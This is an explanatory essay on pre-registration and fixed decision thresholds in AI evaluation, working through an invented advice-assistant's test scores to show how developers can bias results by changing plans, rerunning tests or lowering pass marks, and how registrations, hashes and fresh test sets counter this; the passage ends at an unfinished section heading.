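# Pre-registration and fixed decision thresholds in AI evaluation and development

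## What is fixed in advance, and what for

Pre-registration means recording how testers will run and analyse a test, and what decision will follow from the result, before any result exists. The record is time-stamped. Medicine and later psychology adopted the practice because researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data tend to choose one that supports their hypothesis. In AI evaluation, a developer writes down before the test which questions the model will get, what score counts as a pass, and what will happen to the model if it passes or fails.

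The people who build an AI system are very often the people who test it, and they want it to do well. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting AI evaluations, lists ways a commercial developer can make its system look better without falsifying anything. It can report only the benchmarks (standard test collections) on which its system does well, compare the system with rivals only where the comparison is favourable, or pick the most flattering metric.

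An invented case makes the choices concrete. A company has built an assistant that gives people advice, and tests it on 1,000 questions, marking each answer acceptable or not. Among the questions are four subsets of 50, which the company also scores on their own because mistakes there would be costly or easy to overlook. The pass marks are 85% for the whole test and 80% for each subset, and the assistant has to reach all five. Suppose version 1 does this:

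| Part of the test | Questions | Pass mark | Acceptable answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 50 | 80% | 43 | 86% |
| Legal | 50 | 80% | 41 | 82% |
| Questions from minors | 50 | 80% | 44 | 88% |
| Non-English | 50 | 80% | 37 | 74% |
| All other questions | 800 | none | 697 | 87.1% |
| Whole test | 1,000 | 85% | 862 | 86.2% |

The assistant clears the overall mark and misses one subset by three questions. The launch date, let us say, is two weeks away.

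### The plan, the score and the rule

What happens next depends on what the company has fixed in advance. It can fix the plan, meaning which questions it asks, of which model version, how many times, and with what harness (the software around the model during a test, including its prompts, tools and memory). It can fix the score, meaning the result for one named version. And it can fix the rule that connects scores to decisions. It is easier than one might think to fix some of these and not the others, and leaving any one of them open gives the company a way around the 37.

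If the plan isn't fixed in advance, the company can drop the non-English subset after the test. The assistant answered 825 of the remaining 950 questions acceptably, so the overall score rises to 86.8%, and every remaining subset passes. The company may have a respectable reason for this, such as launching in English-speaking countries first, but it had that reason before the test and did not act on it then. Such choices can change a result greatly, and a researcher who tries more than one can report only the best result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from earlier work on social media. With the same data and model, predicting whether a post would get at least ten re-posts gave an accuracy close to 100%, while predicting how many it would get explained only about 35% of the variation.

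Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a company that has not fixed how a test will be scored may be tempted to run it again for a better result. Suppose the assistant has a 76% chance of an acceptable answer on any non-English question, which is below standard. A single run of 50 questions will still reach 40 acceptable answers about 32% of the time. If the company may run the subset three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to about 68%, even though the assistant has not improved. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) explains that this problem is worse with AI models than with human subjects because another run takes seconds and costs pennies, and the abandoned runs usually do not appear in the published account. In a simulation, Vaccaro tried 2,430 variants of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency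 to be pulled towards a number one has just seen. Some variants showed a strong human-like effect, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Vaccaro proposes registering the exact model version, the limit on retries and the decision rule before collecting data.

Even when the plan and the score are settled, the company can still change the decision rule. Someone there observes that 50 questions is a small sample, that the difference between 37 and 40 could be luck, and that 70% would be a more sensible mark for subsets. The statistical point is correct, but it applies equally to the legal subset, where 41 may be a lucky score from an assistant that is really below standard, and nobody proposes raising the mark there. An argument that people make only after failures pushes decisions towards release, even if it is sound every time. A milder change would be to require 80% across the four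 subsets together, which the assistant would pass with 165 out of 200, or 82.5%.

*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a proposal for systems of release gates, treats adjusting a threshold after seeing outcomes as a form of selection bias. It recommends defining success beforehand, which also makes explicit how many safe systems the gate may block (false failures) and how many risky ones it may let through (false passes). Lowering the threshold reduces false failures but increases false passes. A company may reasonably want that trade-off, but it will judge it better when no particular launch depends on the decision.

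*Located but Not Releasable* (2026), a machine-learning study, is a very strict example. Before taking any measurement, the researchers archived a file of thresholds, evaluation sets, statistics and ready-written conclusions for every outcome, along with a hash (a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file). They ruled out lowering a threshold afterwards. All three gates in the study's first stage failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage. This is one team's account of its own work, but it shows a settled plan for what to do after a failure, which the advice company lacks.

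### Freezing the score before further work

Suppose the company accepts the failure and decides to improve the assistant's non-English answers. Before anyone changes the model, the company should do a score freeze, which means recording version 1's results in a form nobody can alter. The record needs more than the 86.2% figure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs, along with the model version, provider, test code version and all settings. It also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final test, which makes it harder to present a lucky development run as the final test later.

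The frozen score can serve as a baseline. Suppose version 2 scores 42 on the non-English questions, which is a pass, and 38 on the medical ones, which is a failure. Compared with version 1, it gained five points on the first set and lost five on the second, and the logs show which medical questions the assistant used to get right. Without version 1's scores and logs, the company cannot tell whether the repair caused the medical failure, whether the medical answers were always unreliable, or whether somebody changed the harness between the two runs.

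A freeze also keeps the test result independent of the work that follows. The 37 is good evidence about version 1 because nobody used those 50 questions to shape it. Once the engineers have read the 13 bad answers and trained the model on similar material, the 42 partly measures how well they fixed those 13 failures. Freezing the old score preserves the one clean measurement and marks the point after which scores on this test should be given less weight. To get a trustworthy score for the new version, the company needs fresh questions. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for generating personalised content, applied the same rule to its own experiments. Once the formal test data had been revealed, the researchers could not tune a later version on them and then present them as independent evidence again. They also capped the number of modifications and kept a record of every failed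 attempt.

A frozen record also supports sign-off, the recorded decision by a named person or body that a system may go forward. If a safety officer signs for version 2 in June and complaints about its Spanish answers arrive in September, someone will want to know whether the officer had seen only the 42, or also the 37 and the fact that the engineers had seen the questions. A frozen record would show this. Without one, the company has to rely on the recollections of people who by September have an interest in remembering a particular version of events.

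### Data for building, choosing and judging

The discount on version 2's score follows from an older rule in machine learning. Developers fit a model to a training set and compare candidate versions on a separate validation set, going back and forth as often as they like. Enough rounds of this will also fit the model to chance features of the validation set, so developers keep a third body of data, the test set, to estimate how well the chosen version performs. Hofman and colleagues write that to serve this purpose, the test set must be used "once and only once". If a developer sees a disappointing test score, adjusts the model and tests again, the second score is no longer an unbiased estimate of performance on new data.

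Machine learning researchers are taught not to tune a model on its test data, but the rule is easy to forget. Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students in machine learning work through a pre-registered prediction exercise, then asked what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three said they would go back to the test data, for example by trying different settings and checking whether the score improved, and two of them thought it should be possible to keep updating the pre-registration. All six had just heard an explanation of why not to do this. Six students from one university department are far too few to estimate how common the problem is.

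With language models, the questions used to tune the prompts and the rest of the harness must also be kept separate from the test questions, because tuning a prompt on the test questions inflates the score just as training on them does. The International Network's guidance describes failing to do this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It suggests using a handful of items for informal exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final evaluation. It adds that these shares are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. If the advice company had only its 1,000 questions, this split would leave 200 or 300 for the final test and 10 to 15 in each subset. The company would do better to write separate questions for tuning and keep all 1,000 for the final test. Carro and colleagues recommend specifying in advance which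 tests will be used to track progress during development and which will be used to judge the finished model.

Another safeguard is to withhold the test set from the developer. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have long kept the right answers secret. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme that evaluates models on blind test data, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

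### Exploring and confirming

The engineers should still read the 13 bad answers closely. They might find that nine involve doses or sums of money, and suspect that the assistant mishandles units in languages other than English. This is exploratory work. According to Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, such work need not begin from a definite hypothesis, may use any data, and deliberately uses freedom in the analysis to find something unexpected. Confirmatory work tests a precise claim, stated beforehand, on data other than those that suggested it, with as little freedom in the analysis as possible. For example, the engineers could use 50 new questions to test the claim that version 2 answers at least 80% of non-English questions acceptably.

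Problems arise when researchers present exploratory work as confirmatory. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles in biostatistics and concluded that most published studies of statistical methods are essentially exploratory, even if some look confirmatory. *Position* (2024) makes the same criticism of empirical research in machine learning. A benchmark table in a paper on a new method is very often the final product of a long search, even though it looks like the outcome of a test.

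Pre-registration separates analyses planned in advance from those chosen after seeing the results, but only if the plan came first. Because anyone can query a model in seconds, a researcher could run the experiment, see the results and then register the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this in studies that use language models to label or generate data. The researcher registers the experiment and a list of eligible models, then runs the experiment on the first eligible model to come out after registration. Since that model does not exist when the plan is registered, the researcher cannot tune a prompt to it beforehand.

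Insisting on the boundary could discourage exploration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), a dialogue about research on language processing, raises the worry that supervisors will steer students away from exploratory work if registered work looks more trustworthy and is easier to publish. For the advice company this is a minor risk, since its engineers spend their days exploring.

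### When the low score is the convenient one

A capability trigger is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that requires stronger safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes such thresholds as levels of capability at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, leading AI companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risk. Unlike a pass mark, which lets a system go forward, a trigger makes going forward slower and more expensive once it is reached, so the developer is tempted to aim for a low score.

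Suppose the company also gives the model behind its assistant 100 hacking exercises, with a trigger at 30 solved, and the model solves 24. The company would be tempted to stop there, although better prompts, more attempts or more computing time might have raised the score to 35. Evaluators call drawing out what a model can do "elicitation", and the International Network's guidance warns that without effective elicitation a test can miss abilities the model has but does not display under default settings. The guidance also says evaluators should record and justify whether the model's safeguards were switched on. If they were, the model may have failed some exercises because it refused them, not because it was unable to solve them.

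The plan should therefore constrain the tester differently for a pass mark than for a trigger. For a pass mark, it should cap the number of attempts, since a lucky run could produce an undeserved pass. For a trigger, where a lucky run is a useful warning, it should set a minimum effort below which a low score does not count. None of the sources cited here describes the difference in quite these terms, but it follows from who benefits from each result.

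Triggers are also harder to pin down. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a survey by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk concerns a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, while Google DeepMind's threshold concerns enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Both are described in words, so somebody still has to decide which score on which test meets them. If that is left open, the trigger can drift as easily as the 80% did. Anterola and colleagues add that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold.

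### Rules that are fixed wrongly

An obvious objection to fixing choices in advance is that they may be bad choices. The advice company might have chosen 50 non-English questions that resemble nothing its users ask, and then it would have no good reason to hold to the 80% threshold. Hofman and colleagues concede that a researcher can pre-register a metric that is a poor proxy for success in real use, or an unrepresentative data set. The objection is stronger for dangerous capabilities, since developers would be setting thresholds for systems nobody has seen. In an earlier version of its scaling policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic declined to specify thresholds for certain capabilities because the right level and the right safeguards were not yet clear, and promised continuing assessment instead. It never set a threshold for cyber attacks,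 and Anterola and colleagues report that the February 2026 version of the policy dropped the category.

Testers are usually allowed to deviate from the registered plan if they report each deviation and the reasons for it, and Carro and colleagues build this into their protocol. This deals with honest mistakes in the plan, but it may not deal with a bad pass mark, since a company can still lower its mark as long as it discloses the change. It is safer to apply the old rule to the current system and write a better one before the next version's results exist, at least where the old rule's error would block a good system. If the error would release a dangerous system, the company should stop the release and explain why rather than wait for the next version.

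Several kinds of evidence bear on how much these practices improve decisions. Statistical theory can show how large the errors from reused tests and badly placed pass marks may become, given its assumptions. Experiments show what people and algorithms do when they can see the score. Public benchmarks have been heavily reused for years, but without a control group. AI developers' release decisions are the most direct evidence and the scarcest. Medicine, psychology and regulated products have long records, but in those fields the thing under test does not change every few months.

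## How a plan, a score and a pass mark are put on record

The advice company has frozen version 1's results and is about to start work on version 2, which it will test on 1,000 new questions. Before the engineers begin, someone has to write down how the company will run that test. Researchers have published several templates for such a document, which overlap substantially, but none covers everything the company needs, and the largest omission concerns the pass mark.

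### What goes into the plan

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. Evaluators begin by writing down why they are doing the evaluation and, separately, what they will measure, because many people start from the measurement and never state the purpose. For the advice company, the purpose is to decide whether version 2 can go to the public, and the measurement is the share of acceptable answers. In phase 2 the evaluators choose their methods and specify the analysis. In phase 3 they write a project plan that lists the timetable and resources, and ask colleagues to comment. They pre-register at step 3.2 by submitting everything they have written so far to a time-stamped repository. They collect data (phase 4) only after pre-registering, then analyse it (phase 5) and draw conclusions (phase 6). At step 6.4 they file a final report beside the original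 plan and explain each deviation. The plan should also name the progress tests and the final tests separately.

The registration can be private or public. Carro and colleagues see a particular advantage in making it public, because other people may then ask for changes. If a team had secretly run its test before registering its plan, even a small change to the plan would mean running the test again.

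The protocol is loose in step 5.1, where the evaluators explore the data and may adjust the analysis plan before carrying out the analysis in step 5.2. The safeguard is that they must report any change at the end. This works for a research paper, whose readers can discount the result, but less well for a product launch, because the assistant may already have users by the time anyone reads about the change.

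Carro and colleagues also leave the release decision out of PREP-Eval, because it depends so much on context. An error rate of 1% may be acceptable in software that classifies images and catastrophic in a self-driving car. The company therefore has to add the pass marks and their consequences itself. The paper contains no case of a team using the protocol from the start. Of its six worked examples, five apply the protocol to studies that other researchers had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical.

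Hofman and colleagues register twice because a plan written before training cannot describe the finished model. Their first form has nine questions, which researchers answer before training anything. They state what they want to predict, from which data, how they will set the test data apart, which metric they will use (with any threshold it needs) and which simpler methods they will compare against. They may look at the data beforehand to find missing values or odd ranges, but not at how the inputs relate to the outcome. After that they can train and validate as often as they like. When the model is final, and before anyone opens the test set, they fill in a second form. Its five questions cover the method and its settings, any earlier access to the test data, any secondary analyses, and whatever has changed since the first form. In the worked example, which predicts who survived the sinking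 of the Titanic, the researcher reports dropping sex and age from the inputs.

The two-step arrangement suits the advice company because the engineers have to choose the pass marks on the first form, before they know how well version 2 performs. If they waited until version 2 was finished, they would already know from their validation questions that it gets, say, 82% of non-English questions right, and a pass mark of 80% would then look reasonable.

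Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents covers the details that matter most with language models, which the other two templates do not go into. Researchers using it give the exact version of the model, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" rather than just "GPT-4", and the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. They record every prompt word for word, since small changes in wording or even formatting can change the answers. They list the sampling settings, which control how much the model's answers vary, and the maximum answer length, time limit and number of retries. If another model marks the answers, they register its version and prompt. They also decide in advance how to treat refusals, because counting them as failures, leaving them out or asking again can give quite different scores.

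Vaccaro also has researchers describe their pilot work: how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether the early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one is not wrong, but readers should know about it because the researcher may have picked the prompt that gave the expected answer. Researchers may use designs with several stages if they register the rule for moving between them. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens (word fragments) if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switches to harder items if it is above 90%.

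### Hashes and time stamps

A plan only counts as a pre-registration if other people can tell that it came before the results. A hash provides part of the proof. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A company can therefore give an outsider the hash and keep the plan confidential until the test is over. If the file is short, the outsider could guess its contents by hashing every likely version, so the company should add a line of random characters to the file before hashing it.

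A hash by itself shows only that the file has not changed since someone recorded the hash. Proving that the plan existed by a given date also requires someone outside the company to record the date. Psychologists use registries such as the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, which time-stamp a document and can keep it private until its author is ready to publish.

They do not show that the results came after noon on 1 June. The company could have run the test on 31 May, found that the weakest subset scored 39, and registered a pass mark of 39 the next morning. To rule this out, the test needs something the company could not have had before registering, such as the questions. An outside firm can write them and hand them over only after it receives the hash. Thomas and colleagues rely on the same principle when they propose registering a study for a language model that has not been released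 yet.

A developer could also register several plans, wait for the score, and then reveal the plan that suits it. For example, it could file ten hashes, one for each pass mark from 76% to 85%. A registry that lists all of the developer's entries would expose this, as would an outside firm that accepts only one plan per version.

Time stamps do not guard against a pass mark that was set too low or pilot runs that nobody mentions. Vaccaro tries to address unmentioned runs by requiring researchers to disclose their pilot history and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Researchers can still lie, as Vaccaro admits, but putting a false statement on record is riskier than staying silent. Publishing the code afterwards lets others repeat the final analysis, but it does not show them the versions that the researchers tried and abandoned.

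### Registration in three recent studies

Three machine-learning papers from 2026 describe their registrations in enough detail to illustrate the practice. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) examines whether interrupting a reasoning model once it keeps giving the same interim answer can save computing time. The researchers listed 3,520 rules for when to interrupt and fixed three gates. The most cautious gate allowed a loss of at most one percentage point of accuracy and required a saving of at least 10% of the tokens, with some saving in at least 80% of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. They committed to leaving the test data unread while they selected a rule, to freezing and hashing the set of rules, and, if no rule passed a gate, to reporting that as the finding.

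No rule passed any of the gates on the data reserved for selection. On the training portion, 478 rules had passed the cautious gate, so a team that reported only on that portion could have announced a success. The registration also settled some closer calls. The researchers had decided to give each of the 18 combinations equal weight, and the best rule within the accuracy limit then saved 0.2% of the tokens. If they had weighted every problem equally, the best such rule would have saved 9.1%, which would still have failed, but they would have been much more tempted to dispute the result. In a follow-up comparison, a different stopping signal met the accuracy and saving requirements but saved tokens in only 14 of the 18 combinations (78%), and the researchers counted that as a failure too.

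Mo and colleagues could fairly easily keep their promise about empty gates, because they argue that this way of interrupting a model does not work. The advice company would be under pressure to break such a promise. The paper is also inconsistent about a rival method, DEER. According to the main text, DEER passed all three gates, but according to the appendix on the registration, the cautious gate was empty for DEER as well.

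*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) studies why small language models learn some rules of English during training, such as using "she" after a girl's name, and then lose them. The paper lists all 42 registered predictions, of which 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored. One of the failures missed its threshold by 0.008. The failures include both scored predictions of the researchers' own theory about where the boundary lies between rules that survive and rules that are lost.

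The unscoreable category is useful, but a researcher could abuse it by moving embarrassing results into it. Li and Sreedhar guard against this by defining the category beforehand. A prediction becomes unscoreable if the measuring instrument fails a set check, or if an edit to the training text damages unrelated abilities. They voided one prediction that would otherwise have counted as correct because an edit had done such damage.

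They scored the results with a program they had frozen in advance. For the main set of interventions, they also wrote a second program from scratch, using only the registered text, and confirmed that the two programs agreed on artificial data before they read any real results. Writing a second program this way is a good test of whether a plan is ambiguous. They also set aside three random seeds for a replication. When they submitted the paper, they had trained 18 models with those seeds but had not looked at any of them, and they plan to score them exactly once. Their rules forbid adding seeds after reading a verdict.

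The most detailed record of timing is in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), by an independent researcher who rebuilt part of a published simulator for a four-legged robot. Its table lists 35 decision rules, each with the time between committing the rule and obtaining the data that tested it. In 34 cases the rule came first, by 2 minutes to 121 hours, and in 12 of those the gap was 12 minutes or less. The other rule came 2.9 hours after its data, and Singh withdrew the claim to have pre-registered it but left it in the table. A gap of a few minutes is enough if the researcher had not already seen the result, but when a calculation takes only minutes, the time stamp can't rule out a private trial run just before the rule was committed.

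Singh's table also includes an amendment. One rule compared a method with a quantity that turned out not to exist in the stored data. Singh wrote a replacement rule, committed it 9 minutes before computing the new figure, and kept both rules in the table.

All three studies kept their registrations in the researchers' own repositories, and Mo and colleagues state that they did not use an outside registry. Such repositories usually run on Git, a system that stores each change to a file with a date and a hash. But the date comes from the researcher's own computer, and whoever controls the repository can rewrite its history. Rewriting changes the hashes, which an outsider can detect only by comparing them with an older copy. Singh reports having rewritten the history once, which changed the hashes of two commits cited in the paper, so the table now identifies the early commits by their titles.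 There is no sign that this was improper, but readers have to take the order of events partly on trust.

A record that the researchers keep themselves does not protect against a dishonest author. It still helps an honest one, because a written rule prevents people from misremembering what they intended. The published failures in the ledger and the withdrawn claim in Singh's table are some evidence of good faith. A commercial developer whose launch depends on the result should not expect the same trust, and it could lodge the hash with somebody else in a few minutes.

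### A registration for the advice company

Here is a complete registration for version 2, in two parts, as Hofman and colleagues recommend. The company, the outside firm and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Part A: registered on 2 April, before work on version 2 begins |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether version 2 may go to the public. |
| Questions | An outside firm writes 1,000 new questions: 50 medical, 50 legal, 50 from minors, 50 non-English and 800 others. It adds a reserve of 10 for each subset and 40 others. It keeps them all until it has the hash of Part B. |
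| Runs | One run, one answer per question. If no answer arrives because of a technical fault, the operator may try again up to three times and logs each attempt. Any answer that arrives counts. A question still without an answer counts as unacceptable. |
| Scoring | Two graders from outside the development team mark each answer separately against the firm's written criteria. A third settles disagreements. A refusal is acceptable only where the criteria say so. |
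| Faulty questions | Before the run, the graders read all the questions and replace faulty ones from the reserve. Once the run has started, every question stays in the score. The graders list faults they find later in the final report. |
| Pass marks | At least 850 of 1,000 overall and at least 40 of 50 in each of the four subsets. Version 2 must reach all five. |
| If it passes | The safety officer may sign the release. The officer may also refuse, with written reasons. |
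| If it fails | Version 2 does not go to the public. A later version needs a new registration and new questions. |
| If the test is invalid | The test is invalid if the operator ran the wrong version, if logs are missing, or if more than 10 questions have no answer. An invalid test counts as a failure. |
| Amendments | The company may raise the pass marks but not lower them. It may amend other entries until the firm releases the questions. Each amendment carries a date, a reason, both company signatures and a new hash, and the old text stays on file. After the release of the questions there are no amendments. The final report lists every deviation. |

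| Entry | Part B: registered on 1 June, before the firm releases the questions |
|---|---|
| System | Version 2, with the hash of the model file; the harness, with its hash; the full prompt and all sampling settings, attached. |
| Development history | Version 1 scored 862 of 1,000 overall and 37 of 50 on non-English questions. For version 2 the engineers tried 14 prompts on 400 separate tuning questions. Nobody at the company has seen the new test questions. |
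| Changes to Part A | None. |
| Signatures | The head of development, for the development history. The safety officer, for the decision. The outside firm, for the date on which it received each hash. |

The entry on faulty questions is strict because people look for faults where they have a reason to, among the questions that the assistant got wrong. Version 1 missed 13 of the 50 non-English questions. If the company had reviewed those 13 and removed four as badly worded, the score would have risen from 37 out of 50 to 37 out of 46, which is 80.4% and a pass. Nobody would have looked for bad questions among the 37 that the assistant got right. Reviewing all the questions before the run avoids this bias. However, almost any set of 1,000 questions contains a few bad ones, and if the review misses some, an assistant will occasionally fail when it should have passed.

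The rule on amendments is also deliberately asymmetric, being stricter about lowering the marks than about raising them. After April the engineers will learn how version 2 performs on their own validation questions, and any wish to lower the marks will probably come from those results. A wish to raise them is less suspicious. The safety officer's right to refuse after a pass also favours caution, in case the test missed something dangerous.

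An invalid test counts as a failure because the company has to show that the assistant is good enough. By the same principle, if the test for a capability trigger, such as the 100 hacking exercises, is invalid, the company should act as if the model had scored high enough to reach the trigger.

Three parties sign because each can vouch for something different. The head of development knows how many prompts the engineers tried. The safety officer will have to answer for the release, and should not report to the head of development. The outside firm supplies the only date that the company cannot alter. The signatures do not establish whether 80% and 85% are sensible marks for tests of this size, which is a statistical question.

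### Recording the score

When the graders have finished, the company should produce the score sheet with a script that works directly from the stored answers and marks. Li and Sreedhar produce every figure and table in their paper this way, so that nobody enters a number by hand. They also delete nothing, and keep the output of failed runs under new names. Before any engineer reads an answer, the company sends the outside firm a hash of the logs, the marks and the score sheet. Version 2's result is then as hard to revise as version 1's 37. Complete logs matter even more if the company builds its assistant on another developer's model because, as Vaccaro points out, such a model may change under a fixed name, and the company may then be unable to repeat the test.

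The record also has to include the means of scoring. When Mo and colleagues marked the same stored answers again with a newer version of their grading software, average accuracy rose from the archived 82.6% to 82.9%. Most of the difference came from a single mathematics problem, which the old grader had marked wrong because the model wrote two terms of a sum in a different order from the answer key. The problem occurred in six of the 18 combinations and moved each of those six scores by a full point. They also found a worse fault. If one component was missing from the installation, the grader marked 0.5 as wrong where the key had ½, and gave no warning. They now test the grader on known answers before any grading. The change in accuracy did not affect any of their gates, but an assistant that scored 849 out of 1,000 could pass or fail on one such question. With human graders, the company's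 equivalent is to store the written criteria and each grader's separate marks.

### Speed and rigidity

Carro and colleagues answer the usual complaint that pre-registration takes too long by arguing that most of the work has to be done anyway. Doing it early, they say, can save a team from discovering after an expensive round of testing that it has too few data points or has forgotten to test an important ability. They mention that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2024 that it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality. This is encouraging because the institute has to work quickly, but the institute is describing its own practice, and Carro and colleagues give no figures for the time saved.

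For the advice company, most of the work goes into the first registration. Version 3 can reuse nearly all of Part A but needs a new set of questions and a new Part B. The questions will probably take the most work. Reserving material for a clean test also takes resources in research. Li and Sreedhar trained 18 models that they left unread, which used about 8 of their roughly 36 hours of computing time for training.

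Horton and other economists wrote that if an experiment on a language model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is hard to see what anyone gains by registering it. Vaccaro instead concludes that registration has to limit how many versions of an experiment a researcher tries when cost no longer does.

The usual reply to the objection that pre-registration is too rigid is that researchers may deviate and explore as long as they say so. Vaccaro concedes that researchers who register a plan will still sometimes have to report an analysis they now consider second-best. In a more rigid form of pre-registration, reviewers accept a paper based on its plan before the researchers run the experiments. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on this model in 2020 and 2021. Hofman and colleagues consider it harder to implement because it requires finding qualified reviewers, whereas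 ordinary pre-registration needs only a third party to time-stamp a document.

Allowing deviations answers the complaint better for research than for release decisions. Readers can treat a result with more caution when the researcher has deviated from the plan, but a company that deviates from its pass mark must still either release the assistant or not. This is why the registration above permits so little deviation once the questions are out.

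Registration is not always worth the effort. Carro and colleagues advise against their protocol for purely exploratory work, evaluations on very short timelines, and routine tests whose methods and decision criteria are already standard. Hofman and colleagues expect less benefit where new data arrive every day, because a model that only looked good on its test set will soon perform poorly in use. Finding out this way may be acceptable for a firm that predicts tomorrow's sales, but with an assistant that gives medical advice, people would already have received bad advice by the time the problem was discovered.

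## The statistics of using one test again and again

The registration for version 2 allows one run and requires new questions for each later version. New questions are expensive, so the company will eventually want to reuse the same 1,000. The harm to the scores is fairly easy to calculate if the company decides beforehand which versions it will test, but it can be much larger and harder to calculate if the engineers see each score before they build the next version.

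### The best of several versions

Suppose the pass mark is 85% and an assistant would give acceptable answers to 84% of all the questions its users might ask. On a random sample of 1,000 questions, its score has a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16 / 1,000), or about 1.16 points, so it has about a 21% chance of passing by luck.

Suppose the engineers have built 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 84%, and each version's mistakes are independent of the others'. The company tests all 20 on the same 1,000 questions and puts forward the one with the highest score. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner will score about 84 + 1.87 × 1.16 = 86.2%. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 99%. If the company then tests the winner on 1,000 fresh questions, its expected score is 84% again, because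 it beat the other 19 only by luck.

Version 1 also scored 86.2%, in a single run. An outsider who saw only the two score sheets could not tell which result came from one attempt and which was the best of 20, so Part B of the registration gives the number of prompts the engineers tried.

In practice, the versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true accuracies of the 20 versions vary around 84% with a standard deviation of 1.16 points, the winner will score about 87.1% and have a true accuracy of about 85.5%. The company is right to choose the highest scorer, which is probably better than the average version, and makes a mistake only if it reports the score it used to choose it.

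*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) deals with what statisticians call the winner's curse, which arises here when developers use benchmark examples to search for a better prompt and then report the best prompt's score on those same examples. The paper's remedy is to split the examples into two parts repeatedly, each time choosing a prompt on one part and evaluating it on the other, and then combine the results. The combined score measures the whole procedure of searching and choosing, which is what the developers will use.

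Picking the best score overstates accuracy more when the test is small. On a subset of 50 questions, the best of 20 independent versions with a true accuracy of 76% will score about 87%. With a capability trigger, picking the lowest score understates ability in the same way. Suppose the trigger is 30%, and 20 versions of a model can each solve 30% of all hacking exercises of a certain kind. If the company runs each version on 100 of these exercises, the lowest score will be about 21%, well below the trigger.

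### Versions that make the same mistakes

The 20 versions of one assistant share most of their training, so they tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the correlation between any two versions' marks is 0.8. The luck in each score then has two parts. All 20 versions share one part, which accounts for four-fifths of the variance. It moves all the scores together, so the company gains nothing from it by picking the highest score. The other part belongs to each version alone and has a standard deviation of √0.2 × 1.16, or 0.52 points. The winner will score about 84 + 1.87 × 0.52 = 85.0%.

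| Versions tested, all with a true accuracy of 84% | Average best score, independent mistakes | Average best score, correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 5 | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| 20 | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| 100 | 86.9% | 85.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 85.7% |

The shared luck can still mislead the company, because all 20 versions will score too high if the 1,000 questions happen to be easy for this family of models. With a correlation of 0.8, the chance that at least one version passes is about 50%, compared with 21% for a single version.

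Real models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong about 85% of the images, whereas models of the same accuracy with independent mistakes would have agreed on 62%. All 66 models were right about the same 27.8% of the images and wrong about another 4.7%. These images don't affect the differences between scores, so only the rest can make a model score highest by luck.

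Mania and colleagues then calculated how many models one could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Ignoring similarity between models, they got 257,397, provided that nobody chooses the models based on earlier scores. Accounting for the observed similarity makes the number about four times as large. If models are also assumed to make independent mistakes on all images outside an easy group, it rises to about 100 million. Real models violate that assumption, but probably in a way that would make the true number even higher.

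Agreement differs from correlation because accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are independent. For two models at the average accuracy of the 66 classifiers, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Mania and colleagues also ran an automated search over model designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection. Twenty randomly selected designs agreed on 97.5% of the images, but their average accuracy was 96.8%, so the correlation was again only about 0.6.

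Mania and colleagues left open whether models are as similar on other kinds of task. With language models, variation between runs adds luck that is independent for each version, however similar the versions are.

### Versions built after seeing earlier scores

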